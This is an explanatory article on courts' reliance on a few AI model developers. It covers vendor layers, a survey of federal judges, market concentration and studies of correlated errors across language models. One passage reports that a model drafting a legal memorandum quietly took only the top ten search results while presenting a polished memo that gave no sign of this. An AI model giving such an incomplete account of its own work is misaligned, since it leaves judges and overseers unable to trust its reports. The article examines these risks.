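# Courts' dependence on a few AI vendors: shared errors and outside influence

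## Which AI tools courts use and who supplies them

Courts in the United States and elsewhere have begun to use large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to requests. Judges and their staff use them to research the law, summarise filings, build timelines and, in a few places, draft rulings. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own model, but American courts mostly buy products from legal publishers and start-ups or use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Many of those products use models from the same three companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

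Suppose that a thousand judges each ask an AI tool about the law on the same kind of motion, and the same two or three models answer all of them. Each judge still signs the ruling, but a mistake in one model could appear in many rulings at once. The people who train the model, write its instructions or choose the documents it receives would also have some influence over what those judges read before they decide. Ho and Martin (2026) raise a version of this concern about the meaning of legal words in *An AI Playground for the Courts*. They write that a judge who treats a model as a neutral measure of ordinary usage could "quietly transfer interpretive influence to model developers". How much this matters in practice depends first on which tools judges use, how often, for which tasks, and whose models those tools run on.

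### How a model produces a draft

A model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could follow the text so far, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats until the draft is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer first has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjusts it with examples and ratings of good answers. The model's writing therefore reflects some habits of the people who write and rate those answers. For example, Ho and Martin attribute ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve" to data workers in Nigeria and Kenya, who use it much more often than Americans do.

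A model's choice of words usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Feiner (2026) recounts in *All rise for JudgeGPT* how this "spooked" Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who had proposed consulting models on the ordinary meaning of words. Newsom eventually concluded that the small variations resembled those in real speech.

Along with the judge's question, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or vendor writes and the user usually doesn't see. In a court product, these instructions might require a neutral tone, a fixed order of headings, or citations only to documents that the product supplies. Most legal products also use retrieval, in which software searches a database of cases and statutes and passes selected documents to the model before it writes.

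A party that moves for summary judgment asks the court to decide the case without trial because the parties have no real dispute about the important facts. A law clerk might upload the briefs on such a motion and ask an AI product for a memo. The product searches its case law, picks out perhaps a dozen passages, and sends them with the briefs and the system prompt to a model that may run in another company's data centre. The model returns a draft within minutes. The clerk can check each citation in it and will probably catch a case that does not exist, but a relevant case that the search missed is much harder to notice.

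Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to analyse how a federal agency had handled public comments on a rule change, in a docket of 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes it produced a structured memorandum with citations. Ho and Martin discovered that it had taken only the top ten results of each search when they went through its individual steps. Nothing in the polished memo would have led a reader to suspect this.

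### Drafting, screening and deciding

The risk also depends on what a court uses the tool for. Ferrari (2026), in *JudgeGPT*, sorts American uses into core judicial functions, court management and dealings with the public. To assess influence, it helps to sort them instead into drafting, screening and deciding, because a judge sees a different amount of the underlying case in each.

AI drafting in courts ranges from research memos to rulings. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to create case timelines and draft rulings, according to *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026). In a larger trial, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool in February 2026 from Learned Hand, a start-up that makes AI for courts, under a contract worth roughly $314,000. Court officials told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys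 use it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings (*California judges are testing a new AI clerk*). They use it mostly for civil motions, including summary judgment and the approval of class-action settlements, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

The court's spokesperson told CalMatters that the tests use motions that judges have already decided, and that real implementation is months or years away. The contract also allows tests on live cases. Riverside County has a much smaller agreement, worth $10,000, which gives seven civil and probate attorneys access. They use the tool for research memos, and the court's chief executive says that nobody uses it for tentative rulings. Neither court would tell reporters whether the parties know about the tests. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when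 AI wrote an entire document, so a ruling that AI drafted and a judge then edited would not need a label.

Screening means sorting cases or filings before a judge considers them, for example by urgency, complexity or apparent merit. Some screening is already routine. Feiner reports that a review of AI use in the courts by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen found administrative staff using it to process and classify filings. Sorting petitions by merit is more consequential than routing documents to the right desk, and the Los Angeles contract allows for it.

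California's Racial Justice Act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias, and prisoners file these petitions directly with the court. At a judges' luncheon in March, the two judges who lead the Los Angeles court's criminal branch brought up using Learned Hand's tool on these petitions. One judge who attended told CalMatters that the tool would generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or move it forward, and feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The company and the court's executive officer deny any plan to use the tool this way. A spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it has not begun.

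The clearest working example of a model used close to the decision comes from outside the courts. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes, launched an AI Arbitrator that runs on OpenAI's models. The association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* describes it as evaluating the merits of claims and preparing draft awards. When Feiner wrote about the system, it handled only construction disputes decided on documents alone, and only where both sides agreed to use it.

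Each side first submits its position and documents. The system summarises them, lists claims and counterclaims, builds a timeline and sets out the issues. The parties can then correct its work. A human arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments, and confirms or edits each issue. The system then analyses the issues one by one, and the arbitrator comments again. Finally, the system drafts an award with reasons, which the arbitrator can change before signing. The association projects that a case will take 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 for a human arbitrator working alone, with a saving of at least 35 per cent.

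Much of that saving comes from reading less. The arbitrator starts from summaries instead of what may be hundreds of pages of documents. A human still signs the decision, but by then the model has framed the issues and proposed the answer. The association offers as reassurance its own finding that arbitrators disagree with the system about as often as they disagree with one another. That figure cannot show whether the disagreements are about the same points.

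The choice of model can also affect who wins. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* cites findings that different models, and different versions of one model, produce systematically different outcomes, while the parties do not control when new versions are released. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page already lists release notes for version 1.6.

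### From the developer to the judge

Between the company that trains a model and the judge who reads its output there are usually three other parties.

| Layer | What it controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and the release and retirement of versions | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |
| Cloud host | The computers on which the model runs | Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services |
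| Court vendor | The product, most of its system prompt, retrieval, and the choice of model for each task | Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Learned Hand |
| Court IT office or administration | The contract, the accounts and the permitted uses | Los Angeles County Superior Court |
| Judge and chambers staff | The question, the checking and the ruling | |

One company can operate at several of these layers. Google, for example, trains models, rents out computing and offers a chatbot that judges can use directly. Some layers can also be missing. When a judge uses a personal ChatGPT account, neither a court vendor nor the court's IT office is involved.

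Judges can know less about an AI tool than the officials who bought it. In Los Angeles, judges take no part in contract negotiations, for ethical reasons. Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, told CalMatters that until recently she had not known that the Learned Hand tool could be used beyond civil cases. If the chair did not know the scope of the contract, an ordinary judge is unlikely to know which developer's model answered a particular question. In the federal courts, the central administrative office issued interim guidance on AI use, procurement and security in July 2025, but Ho and Martin note that the guidance is not public.

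The number of AI brands on the market is a poor guide to the number of underlying models. Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw and the AI assistant CoCounsel, contracts with the same three developers, according to Constellation Research's *Thomson Reuters brings agentic AI to legal workflows*. LexisNexis' *Protégé General AI* also offers users a choice of models from these developers. A court could therefore draft with Learned Hand, research on Westlaw and double-check on Lexis, under separate contracts, and still be using one developer's model for all three tasks.

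Schoen, a law student, writes in *AI and the Risks Beneath the Surface* that legal AI companies mostly add interfaces and features to the same few models. He is describing legal technology as a whole and gives no count, but vendors' own descriptions of the products courts buy support his claim.

The two companies' cloud providers also overlap. LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé* page lists Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service as its cloud infrastructure, and Thomson Reuters has contracts with the four largest cloud providers. However, LexisNexis also counts the French developer Mistral among its partners, so the list of available models is somewhat longer than three.

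Vendors' assurances tend to cover only one part of a tool. The Michigan Supreme Court hired Learned Hand in August 2025, after a pilot that compared the tool's output with the court's own work in past cases. At the time, the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, called the platform "a closed universe" that draws only on verified legal authorities and guidance from the court. According to Learned Hand (2025), the tool also links each statement to its source so that court attorneys can check it. These assurances cover retrieval, but the models that read the authorities and write the prose still come from outside developers, who trained them on far wider material. Sound documents will not by themselves remove habits of reasoning that a model acquired in training. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but by May 2026 it had not published any results.

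Since August 2026, the models underlying these tools have become more varied and harder to trace. Thomson Reuters released its own model, called Thomson, after spending about $40 million over two years. It started with an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others to run and modify, and trained it further on its own legal content. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that Thomson will first be the default only for reviewing large sets of documents in CoCounsel, while outside developers' models continue to do other tasks.

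Sources differ on which base model Thomson Reuters started from. Thomson Reuters (2026) names Snowdon, a model from a laboratory that the company founded with Imperial College London. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* names Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* also describes the base as Chinese. Both accounts could be true if Snowdon is itself an adaptation of Qwen. Thomson Reuters also says that it has changed the underlying model many times and will keep doing so. Harvey, a competitor popular with law firms, took a similar approach the same month with a model that it trained on top of Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

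Using an open-weight base changes Thomson Reuters' dependence on outside vendors. The company decides where its Thomson model runs and when it changes, which it cannot do with a model it reaches through OpenAI or Anthropic. Thomson still inherits the base model's training, and Thomson Reuters retrained the model partly to bring it into line with the company's own values. Judges see none of this on the screen, where the product is still called CoCounsel.

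### What federal judges report using

The best figures on actual use come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University survey. The researchers listed 1,738 active federal judges (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals) and randomly sampled about 29 per cent of each type. In December 2025 they emailed a short questionnaire to the 502 judges selected, and 112 (22.3 per cent) responded. Judge Rodriguez, the Texas judge who uses AI for draft rulings, is a co-author, but only the Northwestern researchers saw the raw answers.

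Just over 60 per cent of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, while 38.4 per cent had never used any. Only 22.4 per cent used a tool daily or weekly. The table below gives the survey's figures for the percentage of respondents who reported using each tool.

| Tool | Supplier | Daily or weekly | Any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research | Thomson Reuters | 13.4 | 38.4 |
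| CoCounsel | Thomson Reuters | 8.1 | 20.6 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 4.5 | 28.6 |
| Copilot | Microsoft | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| Gemini | Google | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Grok | xAI | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | 0 | 2.7 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 0 | 0.9 |
| Vincent AI | vLex | 0 | 0.9 |
| Harvey | Harvey | 0 | 0 |
| Legora | Legora | 0 | 0 |

Judges mostly use these tools to find and read material. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks, 30.0 per cent said they used AI for legal research and 15.5 per cent for reviewing documents. Two used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, two to make decisions, and five to inform decisions. Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with research at 39.8 per cent, although several did not know what their clerks were doing. AI-written rulings were therefore rare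 in the federal courts at the end of 2025. AI would have influenced judges mainly through research, by affecting which cases they saw and how those cases were described.

Fifteen respondents said in one place that they did not use AI in their work and in another that they used one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight, infrequent use, or both. Some judges may also think of using an AI feature inside Westlaw as just using Westlaw, and so not notice their dependence on AI. One judge who formally prohibited AI in chambers still let clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research, and another wanted access to the AI in Lexis or Westlaw "because I can trust them to find real cases".

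About a fifth of respondents formally prohibited AI in chambers, a third permitted it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. Only 38.9 per cent recalled court administrators offering any training.

The survey acknowledges its limits. With 112 responses, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way for the whole group and far wider for each kind of judge. Six appeals judges replied, too few to support any conclusion about appeals courts. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate, at 33.7 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for magistrate judges. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer, or wary users may have kept quiet, and nobody can tell which effect was larger. News summaries reporting that "over 60% of federal judges" use AI treat a share of the respondents as a share of all federal judges.

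The survey does not cover state courts, where most American judges sit. In California, 51 superior courts had answered records requests from CalMatters by May 2026, and about a dozen of them said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. These vendors also appear in the federal table. The federal figures date from December 2025, before the Los Angeles pilot and the Thomson model, but Ho and Martin were still relying on them in August 2026.

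### How concentrated the market is

Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers account for most use. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), while ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so the index rises quickly when one company dominates.

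The survey's figures allow a rough calculation. Adding up the daily and weekly percentages for all the tools gives 34.1 points. Thomson Reuters' two products have 21.5 of them, or 63 per cent. OpenAI has 13.2 per cent of the total, Microsoft and Google 7.9 per cent each, LexisNexis 5.3 per cent and xAI 2.6 per cent. The index is then

63.0² + 13.2² + 7.9² + 7.9² + 5.3² + 2.6² ≈ 4,300.

A market split equally among slightly more than two companies would have the same score. By this measure, regular AI use among the responding judges was highly concentrated. A legal publisher had a larger share of that use than any AI developer.

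The number is fragile, however, because it is based on 25 judges. Between them they gave 38 responses naming a tool, as a judge who used both Westlaw and ChatGPT every week counts twice. Daily and weekly users count equally, although a daily user may send many times as many requests. If occasional use is included, Thomson Reuters is still the largest supplier, but its share drops to 44 per cent and the index to about 2,660, because many judges had tried ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini without using them regularly.

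A more basic problem is that these shares measure the use of products, while an error in a model can appear in any product that uses it. In the clearest example, one judge in 112 reported ever using Claude, but Anthropic supplies models to Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Learned Hand, so judges may well have read Claude's output without knowing it.

The index at the level of models depends heavily on how Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis divide their requests among AI developers. If both divided them equally among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the same survey answers would give an index of about 2,830, counting Copilot separately. If both sent everything to OpenAI, it would be about 6,780. Neither case describes what the companies do, and Thomson Reuters' own model now takes some of the work. The vendors hold the records of which model answered which request.

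## How one model's errors can spread across many cases

Even if those records showed that one model answered most of the requests, the average number of wrong rulings would not necessarily rise. A model that misleads judges in 5 per cent of cases does so whether ten judges use it or a thousand. But the errors could become correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if each judge erred independently. Correlated errors are the main worry about a monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike.

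### The same average with a wider spread

Let n be the number of cases, p the probability that any one ruling is wrong, and r the average correlation between errors in two different cases. When r is 0, an error in one case gives no information about the next. When r is 1, the rulings are all right or all wrong together. The variance of the number of wrong rulings, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

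n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

Each case adds p(1 − p) to the total variance. Each ordered pair of different cases adds r p(1 − p), and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. Because the pairs far outnumber the cases, they can account for most of the variance even when r is small.

With 10,000 cases a year and a 5 per cent error rate, the mean is 500 wrong rulings a year, whatever the correlation (r) between errors in any two cases. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 22, and nearly every year would have between 430 and 570 errors. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 690.

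A count of errors cannot fall below zero, so a spread that wide has to be lopsided. One pattern that gives an r of 0.1 is about 270 wrong rulings in nine years out of ten and about 2,570 in the tenth. An auditor who checked an ordinary year would find an error rate of 2.7 per cent and have no warning of the bad year. Independent errors average out as cases accumulate, but with an r of 0.1 the standard deviation of the yearly error rate stays near seven percentage points even with a much larger caseload.

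The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and sharing a model does not automatically produce it. A model's mistake about bankruptcy deadlines has no obvious connection with its mistake about expert witnesses, but errors are connected when many cases raise the same question. Suppose the 10,000 cases fall into 100 groups of 100, each group depends on a single legal question, and every judge accepts the same model's answer. If the model always answers a given question the same way, one wrong answer produces an error in all 100 cases in that group. Most pairs of cases have no question in common, so the average correlation over all pairs is only about 0.01. The standard deviation of the number of errors is still about 218, ten times the figure for independent errors.

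Errors in real courts should be less correlated than this, because judges check some answers, facts differ between cases, and a model's output varies between requests. But courts without AI would also make correlated errors, because judges already share casebooks, training and misleading precedents. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make the same point about hiring, where human managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. A court would need to know how much a shared model adds to the correlation that judges' errors already have.

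### Three judges and one model

Courts use panels partly to protect against individual mistakes. In the United States, three judges normally decide a federal appeal by majority vote. Suppose each judge would reach the wrong result 10 per cent of the time. If they err independently, exactly two are wrong in 2.7 per cent of appeals (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three in 0.1 per cent (0.1³), so the panel errs in 2.8 per cent. If all three adopt the answer of one model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the panel errs as often as a single judge would.

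The judges on a partly independent panel of three might adopt one shared answer 60 per cent of the time and decide independently the rest of the time. The panel's error rate would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2.8, or about 7.1 per cent. That is only 2.9 percentage points lower than one judge's error rate, compared with a reduction of 7.2 points for three fully independent judges.

The reasoning behind panels goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters err independently, the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe such results as the technical core of the argument that democracies make good decisions.

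The theorem's weak point is its premise that voters' errors are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call that premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest result, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability makes both of the theorem's premises reasonable. Voters share evidence, training and arguments, which can lead many of them to err together. A shared model would be another common cause of error. If all the judges on a panel used the same model, adding more judges would average out their separate mistakes but not the model's.

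*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, gives a measured example with three voters. If each voter is right with probability a, the theorem predicts that a majority of the three will be right with probability 3a² − 2a³. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this probability falls steadily to a as the correlation between voters rises. In its data the correlation was 0.96. The majority would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time if the signals had been independent, but it was right 59.9 per cent of the time, about the same as one signal alone.

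The same paper points out that the correlation between pairs of voters does not fully determine how a panel of three performs. In the intermediate panel above, any two judges have an error correlation of 0.6, and the panel is wrong about 7.1 per cent of the time. A panel with the same individual error rates and the same correlation, but with the paper's distribution of errors, would be wrong about 9.3 per cent of the time, because two mistaken judges would more often outvote a third who is right.

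### When a more accurate tool makes the group worse

So far, the shared model has been assumed to be exactly as accurate as the judges it replaced, but a court would presumably buy one because it was more accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that greater accuracy does not guarantee better decisions overall when many decision-makers share the same model.

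They imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. If both use it, the firm that hires second gets the candidate ranked second. If that firm had used its own evaluator instead, it would have had an independent ranking of the remaining candidates.

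The proof uses the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluator. Such a level exists because the firm would do better with its own evaluator if the algorithm were only as accurate as the evaluators, since an independent opinion is useful, and better with the algorithm if it were nearly perfect. At that level, the combined quality of both hires is the same as if the first firm had used an evaluator and the second had used an evaluator after an algorithm-using rival had taken its pick. Two firms with human evaluators would have done better, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this level, each firm has a clear reason to adopt it, but together they still hire worse people than if both had used human evaluators.

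The result depends on two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second choice. A firm must also do better, on average, when the rival that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking.

Later work shows limits on how bad the outcome can be. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, allow any number of firms and sources of advice. They show that when each firm makes its own best choice, the total quality of the hires is at least half of the best achievable, provided each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how far sources can violate that condition, the loss is unbounded. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms do much better when they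 use the algorithm's output strategically than when they follow its recommendations.

Courts have the same gap between individual and collective interests. A judge choosing a research tool can see whether it improves their own work, but has no reason to consider the independent opinion that the court system loses when every judge chooses the same tool. The theorem does not carry over directly, however, because judges do not compete for a limited pool of good rulings.

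### People whom every system rejects

Rishi Bommasani and co-authors at Stanford used the term outcome homogenisation for cases where shared algorithms or components give the same person the same result everywhere. Bommasani, Connor Toups and colleagues then tested commercial text, image and speech systems using 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same input more often than the researchers' baseline predicted. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the others already classified correctly.

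The team also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. On darker skin, the models were either all correct or all wrong more often than the baseline predicted, while on lighter skin this happened slightly less often than predicted. The dermatologists showed no such difference.

Those systems were mostly classifiers that predate today's chatbots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in language models, using a simulated job market. Each firm used a model to score the same CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 per cent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be due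 to error.

Hedden and Raghavan think that critics have overstated this harm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten. They accept that a shared algorithm could leave more people without work if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, because independent scores would give each candidate more chances to pass. They consider this unrealistic for hiring because it assumes that extra jobs appear.

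In court, though, the fixed standard is the realistic assumption. A judge reviewing prisoners' petitions has no set number to grant, and if ten more meet the legal test, ten more should go forward, so the reply is much weaker for courts than for employers. But a litigant does not apply to 20 judges at once. The risk in court comes from repeated reviews of the same claim, for example when a prisoner loses, asks for reconsideration and then appeals. If the same model summarises the file each time and keeps leaving out the same fact, the later reviews may add little. This is an argument about what could happen, and the evidence from hiring and dermatology can only make it more or less plausible.

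Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared system also has an advantage, because an investigator can trace a pattern of discrimination to the one algorithm that produced the outcomes. When many systems are involved, the pattern emerges from how they interact and is harder to find.

### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Courts that buy from several developers avoid these problems only if the developers' models fail on different questions. Kim and colleagues tested this with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, where they had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. On the AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 per cent of the time.

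These percentages mean little without a comparison with chance. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts the chance rate at about 13 per cent. The 42 per cent for Hugging Face is therefore more striking, at more than three times chance, than the 60 per cent for Helm, which is slightly less than twice chance.

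Neither figure is a correlation coefficient, so 0.6 should not be used as r in the variance formula. The calculation leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so it does not measure how often their errors coincide. Two models could fail on exactly the same questions, a correlation of 1, and never choose the same wrong answer. They could also fail together no more often than expected by chance, yet give the same wrong answer whenever they did. On a motion that a judge can only grant or deny, there is one wrong result, so any two mistaken rulings agree automatically. The 60 per cent figure is more relevant to the reasons for a ruling, because a court can misstate a legal test in many ways.

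Kim and colleagues found more matching errors between models from the same company. More accurate models also matched more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who compared supplier names would have counted them as two separate models.

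*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports correlation coefficients for 15 newer models. The average correlation between two models' errors on the same question was 0.46 on a general mix of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. The correlation was only slightly higher for models from the same developer than for models from different developers, at 0.53 versus 0.46 on the general mix and 0.40 versus 0.38 on the harder set.

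*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that two models are both wrong. If each model has error rate p and their errors have correlation r, that probability is p² + r p(1 − p). Two models that each err on 10 per cent of questions would both be wrong on 1 per cent if their errors were independent, and on about 5 per cent if the correlation were 0.46.

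The same coefficient gives a rough idea of how much a choice of developers could reduce the spread in wrong rulings across the 10,000 cases in 100 groups. With one model, the standard deviation was 218 wrong rulings. If judges divided their questions equally among three models, it would fall to about 126 if the models' errors were independent, but only to about 174 if the correlation between the models were 0.46. That is a little under half of the reduction that a court might have expected. Chen's questions were not about law, so these figures illustrate scale and are not an estimate for any court.

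Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 67 models a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2 per cent. That was about two and a half times the rate expected from the pairwise correlations, although it amounted to only 17 problems.

In the test closest to a court's work, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, without access to any documents. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. This figure is not comparable with the 60 per cent from Helm, because the paper does not report how often models would agree by chance, and answers can easily coincide when only two or three models miss a question.

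The 15 models were right about 75 per cent of the time on average. By Condorcet's reasoning, a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The models' majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model. The models' answers also did not group by company. Anthropic's Claude Opus answered more like Google's Gemini than like Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

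Some of this overlap came from faults in the questions. Several of the hardest ones were about a document that the models had not received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. Such faults make every model appear to fail together for reasons unrelated to how the models work.

Higher correlations have appeared in forecasting, but they are harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found among human forecasters.

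Much of that correlation may come from the way Spiro defines an error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with the outcome scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if their forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters picked unrelated numbers around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the earlier research used the same definition on similar questions.

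All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault. Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's release and found no detectable effect across 179 questions. However, the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The Metaculus crowd was also far more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to follow them.

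### How much agreement question difficulty explains

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general objection to these measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that a claim of excess agreement always depends on how much agreement the researcher expected, and that earlier researchers expected too little because they ignored how difficult the questions were. Garg co-authored Kim's study and Raghavan co-authored the hiring theorem, both of which the paper questions.

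Two models' errors can be correlated even if neither model influences the other and they share no flaw, because some questions are harder than others. In a simple example, half of the questions are hard, and each model misses 20 per cent of the hard questions and none of the easy ones. Each model is therefore wrong on 10 per cent of all questions, and a researcher who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on 1 per cent. If the models err independently on the hard questions, both are wrong on 4 per cent of those, or 2 per cent of all questions, which gives a correlation of about 0.11.

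Jo and colleagues reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(aθ + d). Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. When they let d vary between questions, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

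However, the method estimates difficulty from the answers of the models under study. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the analysis treats failures on them as expected. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation among them reappeared as other companies' models were added. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the Helm data cannot settle the question. In the Hugging Face data, they still find some monoculture, because the models cluster by developer rather than by what they are good at.

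Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoids the circularity by using people's judgments to measure difficulty. Nine models from seven developers graded 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had also labelled the pairs, and Kohli treated a pair as difficult if they disagreed about it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. It dropped to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs of similar difficulty, so difficulty for people explained only a small part of the overlap.

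Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as k / [1 + (k − 1)r], where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between two graders' errors. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some sentence pairs may have been hard for models but not for people. That would itself be a problem for a court, because the models would share a weakness that judges do not have. However, the task is very different from legal research, and none of these studies includes a comparable test that measures difficulty by disagreement among judges.

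Even if the objection is right, just as many rulings are wrong at once, and they do as much damage as if one model's quirk had caused them. The objection matters for identifying the cause and choosing a remedy. If difficulty explains most of the overlap, judges working without AI might have made the same mistakes, and a model from another developer would probably make them too. Kim's 60 per cent figure is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Kohli's result is better evidence that models share errors that people do not, at least on one kind of task.

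### What training can and cannot fix

If shared errors come from the models, developers might be able to remove them through training. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer with only one training dataset can produce several accurate classifiers that rarely all fail on the same person. The answer depends on where the error comes from.

Training usually involves some randomness, such as the starting values of a model's parameters. Suppose that an error on a particular person's case depends mostly on this randomness. Training again on the same data can then produce a classifier that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods that are replicable, which means that with the same random choices but a new sample of data they usually give the same answer. Let q be the chance that a single training run gets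 the person's case wrong, with q below one half, and let ρ be the chance that a new sample changes the answer. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the probability that k separately trained classifiers all get the case wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k.

If q is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, the expression in brackets is 0.2, so for at least 90 per cent of samples, the probability that three classifiers all fail is at most 0.8 per cent. As long as the expression in brackets is below 1, this bound shrinks exponentially as classifiers are added.

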